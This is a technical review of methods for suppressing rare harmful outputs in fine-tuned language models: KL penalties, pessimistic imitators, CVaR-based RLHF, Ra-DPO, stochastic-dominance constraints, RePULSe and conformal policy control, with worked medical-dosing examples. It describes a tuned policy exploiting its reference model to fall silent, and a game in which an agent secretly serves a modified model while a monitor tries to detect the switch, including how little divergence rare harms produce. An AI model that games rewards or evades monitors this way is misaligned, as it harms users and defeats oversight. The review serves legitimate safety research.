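Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the chats to 512 tokens and trained further. They kept the total KL budgets the same, which halved the allowed divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A developer who watched only the per-token figure would have thought the model was getting closer to its reference. They advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

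GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs that the first-named teacher won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are at most about 5 percentage points, so the damage is clear, but it is less clear that the reference model is to blame. Their argument that it is depends on an estimate. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the tuned teacher is further from real people than from the model that imitates them. But they didn't search any training data for such conversations. Web text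 also includes broken transcripts with one speaker's lines missing, which could make silent teachers more common in the data than in life.

The experiment also does not test parts of the proof. The theorem relies on the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple even without that argument, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and the teacher did not wait for an unprecedented event before falling silent. The researchers considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the full failure, but they did show that a policy can push a real language model into a simple, unhelpful pattern by incurring one KL penalty early on. A reward that scored silence at zero might have prevented this pattern with the same reference model.

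### An imitator that asks for help

They propose using a different reference model, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed for another purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This model, a pessimistic imitator, keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis is that a doctor chooses drug A 90% of the time and drug B 10%, and another is that the doctor chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. The imitator then chooses A with probability 60% and B with probability 10%, and queries the doctor with the remaining 30%.

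A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fixed fraction of the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. If that fraction is less than 1% of the true hypothesis's initial weight, there is at least a 99% chance that the true hypothesis remains plausible forever.

While the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human demonstrator does. Likelihood ratios measured against the imitator are therefore at least as large as those measured against the demonstrator, and so is the tuned model's divergence. This means that a budget of D nats measured against the imitator also holds against the demonstrator, and the tuned model gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

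This fixes the problem with the reference model, but KL divergence is still an average, so a mistake that the demonstrator makes very rarely can still become far more common without exceeding the KL budget.

The requests for help become rarer with time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all steps of the cubed probability of asking has a finite expected value. The requests may still never stop. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t meets this condition and gives about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

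They also simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible hypotheses gave a certain recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. The theorem is little help in predicting these numbers. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, its upper bound on the sum of cubes in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the true sum can hardly exceed 487.

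Nobody knows how to build this imitator for language. Its hypotheses must include the true demonstrator, an assumption that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic, and the developer must guess the true demonstrator's prior weight. If the hypotheses disagree enough, every action gets a probability of zero and the imitator can only ask for help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might stand in for the set of hypotheses. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

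### Attempts at a practical version

The closest workable method is consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir adapted from the copyright-protection method of Vyas, Kakade and Barak in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025). It picks one of several models at random, draws a reply from it, and computes the reply's probability under every model. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the lowest few of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them, so it rarely accepts a reply that only one model would write. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer.

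The chance of a harmful reply is at most the number of tries multiplied by the average chance among the safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. Suppose two of three models are safe and their output distributions overlap by 20%. Guaranteeing that fewer than 1% of prompts go unanswered then takes 44 tries, so harmful replies could be up to 44 times as common as the average for the two safe models.

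Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts using three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. The method never returned a picture with a hidden number, and the share of unanswered prompts fell from 37% with one try to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate in either case could be as high as 12%. The main obstacle for text is that even harmless language models may overlap very little in the probability they give to replies, and this overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the reply. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a step that identifies and excludes models that are unsafe for a given task.

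*POETS* (2026) provides something close to the ensemble Cohen and colleagues had in mind. Its policies share most of one network, so training them takes about as much memory and computation as ordinary GRPO. But *POETS* uses the disagreement between policies to explore promising options rather than to avoid doubtful ones.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward model instead of the reference model. Policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than policies trained without one when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when it was pessimistic. This is some evidence that a pessimistic reward model can partly replace the penalty, although the comparison used win rates, which are a poor measure of rare harms.

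Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL limit. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from unfamiliar situations, so it avoids them. When its expected value falls below −1, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to trigger a given simple event.

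Making L "large enough" is demanding because L has to double for each extra bit in the event's description. An event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an L of at least about a million. The guarantee that the agent performs as well as its best mentor weakens with the square of L, and at that size it is uninformative until roughly 10³⁶ steps have passed. Like Solomonoff induction, the agent is not computable. It also avoids harmless novelty, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities.

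### Objections

Real imitation models may be less uncertain in unfamiliar situations than the theorem assumes. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to copy expert control of simulated robots. The variance of the networks' predicted actions fell to nearly zero away from the demonstrations, where a Bayesian imitator would be uncertain. A KL penalty then pulled the policy strongly towards confident and often poor predictions, and training became slow and unstable.

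Their solution was a reference policy that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations, which frees the agent to explore there. Cohen and colleagues see that freedom as the danger. The two groups want different behavior in unfamiliar situations because one is trying to learn a task quickly and the other is trying to prevent a catastrophe. Language models also differ from these robot controllers, which predicted a single bell curve over actions. Mixtral did assign silence enough probability for the teacher to exploit.

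The theorem doesn't imply that imitators are dangerous by themselves. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. An imitator rarely acts on a possibility to which it assigns a tiny probability. The danger arises when a developer trains a policy to maximise a reward and uses the imitator as the only restraint.

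Readers of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, raised a more practical objection. One wrote that the plan works until somebody wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results in more situations than they can demonstrate, and would reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it were nothing a human might have tried. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but say they have no plan for the very best performance. A limit tied to human behaviour therefore restricts a model most in the tasks for which people most want a stronger one, much as a cap on the likelihood ratio does when useful replies are rare.

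### Harm the reference model already has

One LessWrong reader remarked that "normal does not imply safe". If the reference model gives a wrong dose in one reply out of 50,000, a tuned model with zero KL divergence from it does the same. The pessimistic imitator shares this limitation, since its guarantees don't cover mistakes that the demonstrators actually make. For a typical language model, the demonstrators include everyone who wrote its training text, and not all of them could be trusted to prescribe medicine.

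*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes training under a KL penalty as preserving the base policy and tilting it by the reward. If wrong doses earn the same reward as correct ones, the tilt leaves their relative frequency unchanged at every penalty weight b. To make wrong doses ten times rarer relative to correct ones, their reward must be lower by b × log 10, or about 2.3 × b. This gap is 0.23 when b is 0.1 and 11.5 when b is 5. A heavier penalty therefore helps preserve the reference model's errors as well as its good behavior.

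An unknown harm rate also undermines every limit defined as a multiple of it. The hospital that set M to 5 relied on an error rate of one in 50,000. If the true rate is one in 5,000, the tuned model can err once in 1,000 replies and still stay within the cap, which is ten times the error rate the hospital meant to tolerate.

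## The view that risk belongs in the training objective

If the reference model already gives wrong doses, the reward must make them rarer. Standard fine-tuning does this only weakly because it maximises average reward. Suppose one reply in 50,000 contains a wrong dose, and each wrong dose has a loss of 50. Together they lower the average reward by 0.001, so a policy can offset them all by raising the average reward of its other replies by about 0.001.

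Several groups therefore change the training objective. If the objective is the average reward over the worst 0.1% of replies (CVaR with s at 0.001), the same wrong doses lower it by 1, because each counts 1,000 times as much. Most of these methods also keep the KL penalty.

### Training on the worst replies

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the model writes one reply to each prompt in a batch, and a reward model scores the replies. The training code then updates the model on only the lowest-scoring replies, still subtracting b times the log likelihood ratio from the reward.

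A model that learns only from failures may never learn to produce good replies. To avoid this, Chaudhary and colleagues start from a model already tuned on positive or non-toxic text and train on the whole batch for the first rounds. They then reduce the share of the batch they train on at a steady rate until it reaches the target, s.

The experiments tested GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on completing film reviews positively and completing two sets of online text without toxicity. The table gives the average reward on the hardest prompts; higher is better.

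| Task | Supervised tuning only | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Each RLHF figure averages three training runs. The gains on toxicity are several times larger than the variation between runs. The gain on reviews is less certain, because the standard deviations across runs were 0.37 and 0.51. The risk-averse method also did better in a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, scoring −1.11 against −1.51.

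Some of the gain comes from continuations that make less sense. Given the prompt "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting", the risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved". Although this does not make a better review, the sentiment classifier scored it at 0.69 and the ordinary model's continuation at −1.50.

The "worst cases" in the table are prompts, so the figures show how well the model handles hostile text on average. They don't show how often it gives a terrible reply to an ordinary request. Training has the same emphasis, because with one reply per prompt, the lowest scores in a batch will mostly belong to the hardest prompts. The shares are also large. Chaudhary and colleagues compared values of s from 0.2 to 0.4, far above one reply in 50,000.

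*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* measures the tail separately for each prompt. It uses an equivalent formula for CVaR:

CVaR = highest value over t of [ t − average of max(t − G, 0) / s ]

Here G is a reply's reward minus b times its log likelihood ratio, and the best threshold t is the value of G below which the worst share s of replies falls. A small network learns to predict t. Because G includes the log likelihood ratio, a reply can land in the worst share just by becoming much more probable than it was under the reference model. This effect is modest, since with b at 0.1, a 10,000-fold rise in probability lowers G by 0.92.

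The paper's main idea is to make s an input, so that one model can be more or less cautious depending on the setting. The model has five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, and a small network mixes them according to s. They add about 1% to the parameter count of Pythia-70M. Training used shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and testing used shares in between.

| Model | Safety task, worst 20% | Safety task, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
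|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on worst 10% only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained on worst 90% only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, which scores replies for harmlessness, an objective close to the average left the worst fifth 2.9 points worse, a gap more than ten times the variation between runs. Focusing on the worst 10% did not hurt the broader measure on this task. It seemed to hurt that measure on reviews, but those scores vary by about 0.25 between runs.

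A separate language model judge also rated the adjustable model's safety replies above those of the best fixed-share model in 53% to 59% of comparisons. This second comparison matters because the main scores come from the same kind of cost model that guided training.

The paper offers no rule for choosing s. It notes that studies of energy systems commonly use values between 1% and 10%. Because a user could pick a large s to make the model less careful, it recommends restricting the range in high-stakes uses. Its theorem on untested values of s covers only those between the smallest and largest used in training. A hospital that used this model with s set to the worst 0.1% of outcomes would be outside that range.

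### Risk at every token

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper on Ra-DPO made the claim in dispute, object that risk-averse RLHF looks only at the score of a finished reply. Their own method applies a risk measure at each token. They call the measure nested, because it starts at the end of the reply and works backwards:

risk of the whole = risk( first loss + risk( second loss + risk( third loss + … ) ) )

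Each "risk" can be CVaR or an entropic risk measure, which averages an exponential of the outcome so that bad outcomes count more. Zhang and colleagues prefer nesting because it fits the step-by-step equations of reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that it is more conservative than measuring the risk of the total once.

Nested CVaR can be far more conservative than the CVaR of a reply's total loss. Suppose each of 500 tokens independently has a 10% chance of adding a loss of 1. The worst tenth of replies then have an average loss of about 62. Nested CVaR at the same 10% level gives 500, because it counts only the worst tenth of outcomes at every token. It therefore can't be used to estimate how bad the worst replies are.

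At each position, the token-level objective favors next tokens with a high "risk-aware advantage". This is the value of writing that token and then continuing as the reference model would, compared with the usual value at that point. The objective subtracts b times the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions. Its solution has the same form as the earlier formula for the best policy, with the risk-aware value of each next token in place of the reward.

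So Ra-DPO retains the KL penalty that its abstract describes as possibly insufficient, and changes the value that the penalty is weighed against.

To train on pairs of replies, Zhang and colleagues convert this objective into a loss like DPO's. DPO raises the margin between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected replies. Ra-DPO adjusts the margin by the difference between the two replies' sequential risk ratios:

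sequential risk ratio = sum over positions of risk[ log( reference(token) / tuned(token) ) ]

At each position, the risk measure is calculated over the tokens that the reference model might generate next. If a plain average replaced it, as in the earlier method TDPO, each term would be a KL divergence with the reference model as its first argument, the reverse of the usual penalty.

Suppose the reference model writes some token 1% of the time at a given position, and the tuned model writes it only 0.01% of the time. The plain average is 0.04 nats, but CVaR over the highest 1% of log ratios is 4.6 nats, so Ra-DPO responds strongly to this drop. Now suppose the tuned model has raised the probability of a dangerous token from one in a million to 1%. The log ratio for that token is −9.2, but it hardly affects the plain average or CVaR because the reference model almost never writes the token.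 Both come to about 0.01 nats. The usual KL penalty, with the tuned model first, would be 0.08 nats.

Averaging the lowest log ratios instead would not help, because a one-in-a-million token makes up a tiny part of any 1% tail. (The paper is unclear about whether the average is over low or high values. Its main text requires a concave measure, which suits low values, but its appendix defines CVaR over high ones.) The sequential risk ratio therefore detects the loss of existing abilities well, but it detects rare new harms poorly.

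The loss has two versions. In Ra-DPO1, a larger risk ratio along the preferred reply raises the margin, so drift there can lower the loss. Ra-DPO2 treats that term as a fixed baseline, so of the two risk ratios, only the rejected reply's contributes to the gradient. Zhang and colleagues introduce Ra-DPO2 to make training more stable.

The Ra-DPO experiments used GPT-2 Large on film reviews and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic. They measured drift, as the sum of the per-token KL divergences, and reward accuracy, which is how often the model's implied reward ranked the preferred reply above the rejected one. On reviews, Ra-DPO1 matched or beat TDPO's accuracy with less drift. On the dialogues, Ra-DPO2 almost always had higher accuracy and less drift.

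They also compared the dialogue-trained models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two replies. The first column of figures below adjusts for length, because judges tend to favour longer replies.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO2 | 55.7% | 52.1% |
| Ra-DPO1 | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| TDPO1 | 53.0% | 51.9% |
| TDPO2 | 52.2% | 52.2% |
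| DPO | 44.7% | 51.1% |

The plain win rates are too close to separate the methods, given error margins of up to 1.9 points. Ra-DPO2 leads only after the adjustment for length, by 2.7 points over the better version of TDPO, with error margins of about half a point. The paper is also inconsistent about the opponent, naming a GPT-4 model in a caption but a 12-billion-parameter Pythia chat model in the text. The Pythia model is more plausible, since models with under 3 billion parameters would be unlikely to beat GPT-4 half the time.

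Drift, accuracy and win rates don't measure how often a model produces severe outputs, so all three could improve while wrong doses became ten times more common. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, because it is designed to prevent the loss of reasoning ability that comes with drift. For harm, they recommend adding risk measures to methods that model cost separately from reward.

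### Limits on the distribution of costs

Safe RLHF is the best-known method of that kind. It trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harmfulness, then maximises reward minus the KL penalty, subject to a limit on the expected cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that this limit leaves the tail uncontrolled, because many very safe replies can offset a few terrible ones.

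They propose a stricter standard from economics, first-order stochastic dominance. The tuned model must be no more likely than the reference model to produce a reply above any given cost. Equivalently, if we take equal numbers of replies from the two models and sort each set by cost, the tuned model's cost must be no higher at any rank. A model that meets this standard has a CVaR no higher than the reference model's at every s.

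Take ten equally likely replies from each of three policies, sorted by cost.

| Policy | Costs of the ten replies | Mean | Total improvement ÷ 10 | Total worsening ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Polarised | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Better throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both new policies meet an expected-cost limit of 0.9, although the polarised one makes the worst reply worse. Only the policy that is better across the whole cost distribution meets the stochastic dominance criterion.

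RAD, the method Chittepu and colleagues train with, uses a looser condition that requires the total improvement to reach a set amount and ignores any worsening. If that amount were 0.35, RAD would accept the polarised policy and reject the better one. The reduction in mean cost is improvement minus worsening, so any policy that lowers the mean by a given amount also has at least that much improvement. RAD's condition with equal weights on all ranks is therefore easier to satisfy than the matching expected-cost limit.

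Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the worsening to vanish, and report that it typically approaches zero as training converges. The condition itself doesn't enforce this, because where the tuned model is already worse than the reference model, making it even worse doesn't change the required total.

Weighting the ranks brings the method closer to its aim. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, the polarised policy shows no improvement and fails, while the better policy passes. Different weights correspond to the mean, CVaR and a wide family of other risk measures. But the same weakness remains within the weighted region, so a direct limit on CVaR would be stricter than RAD with CVaR weights.

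To train on this condition, RAD uses optimal transport, which finds the way of matching two distributions that minimizes a chosen total. The training code samples replies from both models, scores their costs, and takes a fixed set of quantiles from each. It then gives each possible match between a tuned cost x and a reference cost y a value of y − x if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The smallest total value over all ways of matching the two sets equals the total improvement. An added entropy term spreads the matching out slightly, so that the total changes smoothly as the model changes. Sinkhorn iteration, a fast routine, can then solve the problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table.

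The solution shows how much each quantile contributes. Training gives each reply a bonus for every quantile its cost does not exceed, and a multiplier increases the bonus while the model falls short of the required improvement. The reward still includes the KL penalty.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and compared RAD with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models and matching thresholds. They also used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two replies was less harmful. All figures are averages of three runs.

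| Model | Replies the cost model rated safe | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 55% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38% / 40% |
| RAD, one quantile only | 88% ± 10 | 40% / 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% ± 0 | 29% / 25% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30% / 21% |

Two of the seven RAD variants have a lower share of safe replies than Safe RLHF, although the paper describes RAD models as consistently safer than the baselines. The equal-weight variant shows no gain, as expected given its looser condition. The gains come from variants that put more weight on high costs.

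The CVaR variant gives the best evidence that a tail objective can do something an average objective can't. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its cost in the weighted tail was lower, and both differences were several times the variation between runs. It also scored lower on helpfulness, which Chittepu and colleagues consider an acceptable trade-off in medical or legal uses. The cost model still rated about 3% of its replies unsafe, which is 300 times a tolerance of one in 10,000.

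### Searching for rare outputs

Any method that trains a model on its own worst replies must first generate those replies. To get 20 replies from the worst 0.1%, the training code must generate 20,000 and discard nearly all of them. If a wrong dose appears in one of every 50,000 replies, collecting 20 examples requires generating about a million.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning stalls for the same reason. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model writes it. As the model improves, it writes fewer bad replies, so training corrects the ones it can still write less often.

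Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find them. The second model learns to imitate a distorted version of the first:

target(y) ∝ tuned(y) × exp( −c × reward(y) )

where c is a positive number that sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. The factor tuned(y) keeps it on replies the first model might plausibly give. Zhao and colleagues train the second model with a form of KL divergence that penalises it for missing parts of the target, because they want many kinds of bad reply instead of one repeated failure. Each step then combines an ordinary reinforcement learning update with an update that lowers the probability of the bad replies found.

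In a toy experiment, DistilGPT2 added two tokens to the prompt "This man is a". With so few tokens, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a list of bad words, mostly swear words, without sampling. The ordinary methods reduced this probability quickly and then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with practically the same average reward.

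That experiment had no KL penalty. With one, the policy that maximizes average return (reward minus the KL penalty) still gives some probability to every reply the reference model can write, including bad ones. Once the model reaches that policy, making bad replies any rarer lowers its average return.

The unavoidable loss of return is small. If the best policy gives a bad reply once in 1,000 tries and b is 2, removing all bad replies lowers return by 0.002 points, by the formula used for the dialogue system that must never curse. A method that lowers return much more than this is probably affecting good replies too.

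The penalty weight b also determines whether bad replies remain because of the objective or because training failed to optimize it. Suppose two replies have rewards that differ by 10 points. With b at 0.2, the best policy multiplies the worse reply's odds relative to the better one by about 2 × 10⁻²², so any such replies that remain are a failure of training. With b at 2, the factor is about 1/150, so even the best policy still produces some bad replies.

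Zhao and colleagues used both weights in their larger experiments, setting b to 0.2 for a 135-million-parameter model and to 2 for Llama-3.2-1B. They trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and counted a reply as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. In both settings, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of bad replies, particularly where bad replies were rarest. It made half as many updates to the main model, because it used half its samples for the search. It also appeared to resist automated attacks better, although that test used only ten prompts.

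Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what a hospital would want to know, because it reports how often a defined event occurs. But the replies were at most 100 tokens long, and the results depended on training the main model almost to convergence. With a lighter KL penalty, training takes longer, and the ordinary methods did much better with their extra updates. A safer starting model would also make the search harder, because the second model would find few bad replies to learn from. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a second model that specialises in harmful replies would be dangerous if someone stole it.

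### What a tail average can miss

All these methods depend on accurate scores for unusual replies. If a cost model gives a reply with the wrong dose the same score as a correct one, the wrong reply won't be among the worst-scoring replies, and neither CVaR nor a search for low rewards will remove it. This could realistically happen, because a reply with a misplaced decimal point can read as well as the correct one.

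False alarms also do more damage in the tail. Suppose the cost model catches every wrong dose but scores 1% of harmless replies just as high. If one reply in 50,000 contains a wrong dose, the worst 1% has about 500 false alarms for each wrong dose, so nearly all the training on that tail is directed at harmless replies. Zhao and colleagues faced a version of this problem because nonsense and irrelevant text tends to score badly. They set their thresholds low enough to exclude most of it and accepted that they would miss some truly undesirable replies.

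Even with a perfect cost model, a tail average can stay the same while one harm grows and another shrinks. Suppose 4% of replies have a loss of 1, one in 50,000 has a loss of 50, and the rest have none. CVaR over the worst 5% is 0.82. If the share of replies with a loss of 1 falls to 3.1% and losses of 50 become ten times more common, CVaR is still 0.82. A smaller tail fraction s reduces this problem but leaves fewer replies to learn from.

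A firm upper limit on CVaR would also limit the probability of any single severe event. Suppose losses are never negative and CVaR over the worst share s of outcomes is at most c. An event with loss L that is no more common than s can then have a probability of at most c × s / L. With s at 5%, c at 1 and L at 50, the limit is one in 1,000. To reach one in 10,000, the hospital would need c at 0.1. Risk-averse RLHF and the adjustable model only optimize CVaR and set no such limit. Anyone who does set one must still check it on prompts outside the training data, because a low CVaR during training does not guarantee a low CVaR on new prompts.

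## The view that limits must be calibrated on data

A hospital can say how often it would accept a wrong dose, but standard fine-tuning has no setting for that. The developer instead chooses a penalty weight b or a divergence budget D, and neither has a fixed relation to harm. The same b can make wrong doses much rarer or leave them as common as before, depending on how the reward model scores them.

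Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, object that users want a particular outcome but algorithms require an instruction, so users have to learn by trial and error which instruction produces it. They propose measuring harm on data and using the risk tolerance to set how far the model may move.

### A penalty set by detectability

A rule that picks b automatically doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, derive b from a game in which an agent secretly serves a tuned model in place of the reference model and earns a reward for each reply. A monitor reads the replies and stops the agent once the evidence of a switch is strong enough. If the monitor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, detection takes about 3 / KL replies on average, where 3 is log 20. (The formula is exact only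 in the limit of very few false alarms.)

The agent's total reward is therefore proportional to its average reward divided by its KL divergence. The policy that maximises this ratio is the usual KL-penalised optimum when b equals the highest achievable ratio. Harris and colleagues find this value of b by bisection. They train a model at a trial value, then raise b if the average reward exceeds b × KL and lower it otherwise.

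They tested the method by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B to write longer continuations of "Once upon a time". Bisection settled on policies between those that barely lengthened their stories and those that lost coherence. But the developer still has to choose a margin. The game has a useful solution only if the reference model's average reward is negative, so the developer first subtracts that average plus the margin from the reward. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 0.1 leads to a divergence of 0.02 nats, and a margin of 1 to 2 nats.

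Detectability is also a poor measure of harm. A harmless change in writing style that adds 10 nats per reply is detectable at once. If wrong doses rise from one in 50,000 replies to one in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.003 nats per reply. Detection then takes about 1,000 replies, by which time one patient on average has received a wrong dose.

### Choosing a policy from safe data

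Conformal Policy Control starts from the risk tolerance. The developer needs a reference policy whose expected loss is already within the tolerance, a sample of that policy's replies with a loss for each, and a tuned model trained by any method.

The sample comes from the reference policy, but reweighting makes it informative about other policies. If a candidate policy would give some reply three times as often, that reply's loss counts three times. The candidates are blends of the two models, each with a different cap M:

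candidate(y) = min( tuned(y), M × reference(y) ) / U

Dividing by U, the total probability left after clipping, makes the probabilities add up to one. The candidate is the reference policy if M is small enough and the tuned model if M is large enough.

Suppose a hospital will accept wrong doses in up to 4% of replies. The reference policy gives a cautious answer 80% of the time, a detailed correct answer 19% of the time and a wrong dose 1% of the time. The tuned model gives these answers 20%, 70% and 10% of the time, respectively. The hospital has 1,000 labelled replies from the reference policy, including 10 wrong doses.

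| M | Detailed answers | Wrong doses | Largest likelihood ratio (M/U) | Cautious estimate of wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 1% | 1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 63% | 3.3% | 3.3 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 71% | 3.75% | 3.75 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 70% | 10% | 10 | 10.9% |

The hospital knows only the last column, which the method computes by adding one imaginary reply to the sample, with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. At M = 2, each of the 10 wrong doses has a weight of 3.33 and the weights of all the real replies sum to 1,000, so the estimate is (33.3 + 3.3) / 1,003.3, or 3.7%.

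The search begins at the smallest M and moves up until the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Here that happens at M = 3, so the search returns M = 2. The true rate at M = 3 would have been acceptable, but 1,000 replies aren't enough to show that. At M = 2, the hospital gets more than three times as many detailed answers as before, and a third as many wrong doses as the tuned model would give.

The order of the search matters because a developer who estimated the harm of every candidate and picked the boldest one that looked safe would favour candidates whose harm the sample understated. The proof compares the real search with an imaginary one in which the loss of the next reply is already known. The real search uses the worst possible loss for that reply, so it never goes further than the imaginary one.

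At deployment, the developer draws a reply from the tuned model and keeps it with probability min(1, M / likelihood ratio), drawing again after each rejection. With M at 2, this keeps every cautious answer, 54% of the detailed ones and 20% of the wrong doses. Overall, it keeps 60% of drafts. When M is below 1, drawing from the reference policy wastes fewer drafts. Changing the tolerance requires a new search but no retraining.

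The final likelihood ratio can exceed M, because dividing by U raises the ratio again. The gap grows with the length of the reply. In the earlier example of 500 positions where the tuned model favours one of two words 60% of the time, an M of 5 keeps only about 5% of drafts, so the largest ratio is nearly 100. The calibration accounts for this because it computes the weights after the division, but M is not a guaranteed limit on the ratio for any single reply.

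### What the guarantee covers

The theorem states that for the policy the search selects,

expected loss ≤ tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) × e

where B is the highest possible loss and e measures how unstable the search is. Roughly, e is the average relative change in the chosen M when one calibration reply replaces another. If that change is 1% and B is 1, the bound for a 4% tolerance is 4.96%, which is close enough for most purposes. For a tolerance of one in 10,000, the same instability gives a bound of 1.01%, about 100 times the tolerance.

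The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The reference policy's true expected loss is within the tolerance.
- Every loss lies between 0 and B.
- All the policies give positive probability to the same replies. Mixing a small share of the reference policy into the tuned model ensures this.
- The reference policy itself passes the cautious test on the calibration data.
- The weights are exact. Exact weights take too long to compute in practice, so Prinster and colleagues treat all earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.
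- The developer can compute each policy's probability for a reply.
- Prompts keep coming from the same distribution, and the same reply to the same prompt keeps causing the same losses on average.

The limit applies to expected loss, averaged over prompts, replies and the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. An unlucky calibration set can produce a policy that exceeds the tolerance, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of this. The theorem doesn't limit CVaR, but it can limit the probability of one specified event, such as a wrong dose.

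A strict tolerance also requires a lot of calibration data. Suppose wrong doses occur in one of every 50,000 replies, the tolerance is one in 10,000, and the hospital wants a policy that could make wrong doses four times as common. Even if the sample contains exactly the expected number of wrong doses, the imaginary reply keeps the estimate above the tolerance until the hospital has 200,000 labelled replies.

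### What the experiments tested

Prinster and colleagues' medical experiment, which sounds closest to the hospital's problem, used their generalisation of conformal risk control rather than policy control. The method chose a cut-off for removing doubtful claims from answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had already written. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the setting changes, but this share can rise or fall as the cut-off gets stricter. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, a stricter cut-off that removes a true claim raises the false share from 25% to 33%.

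Over 25 random splits of the data, the generalised method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target tested. It also retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. This is useful evidence for filtering medical answers, but the experiments did not constrain how far a model moved from its reference model.

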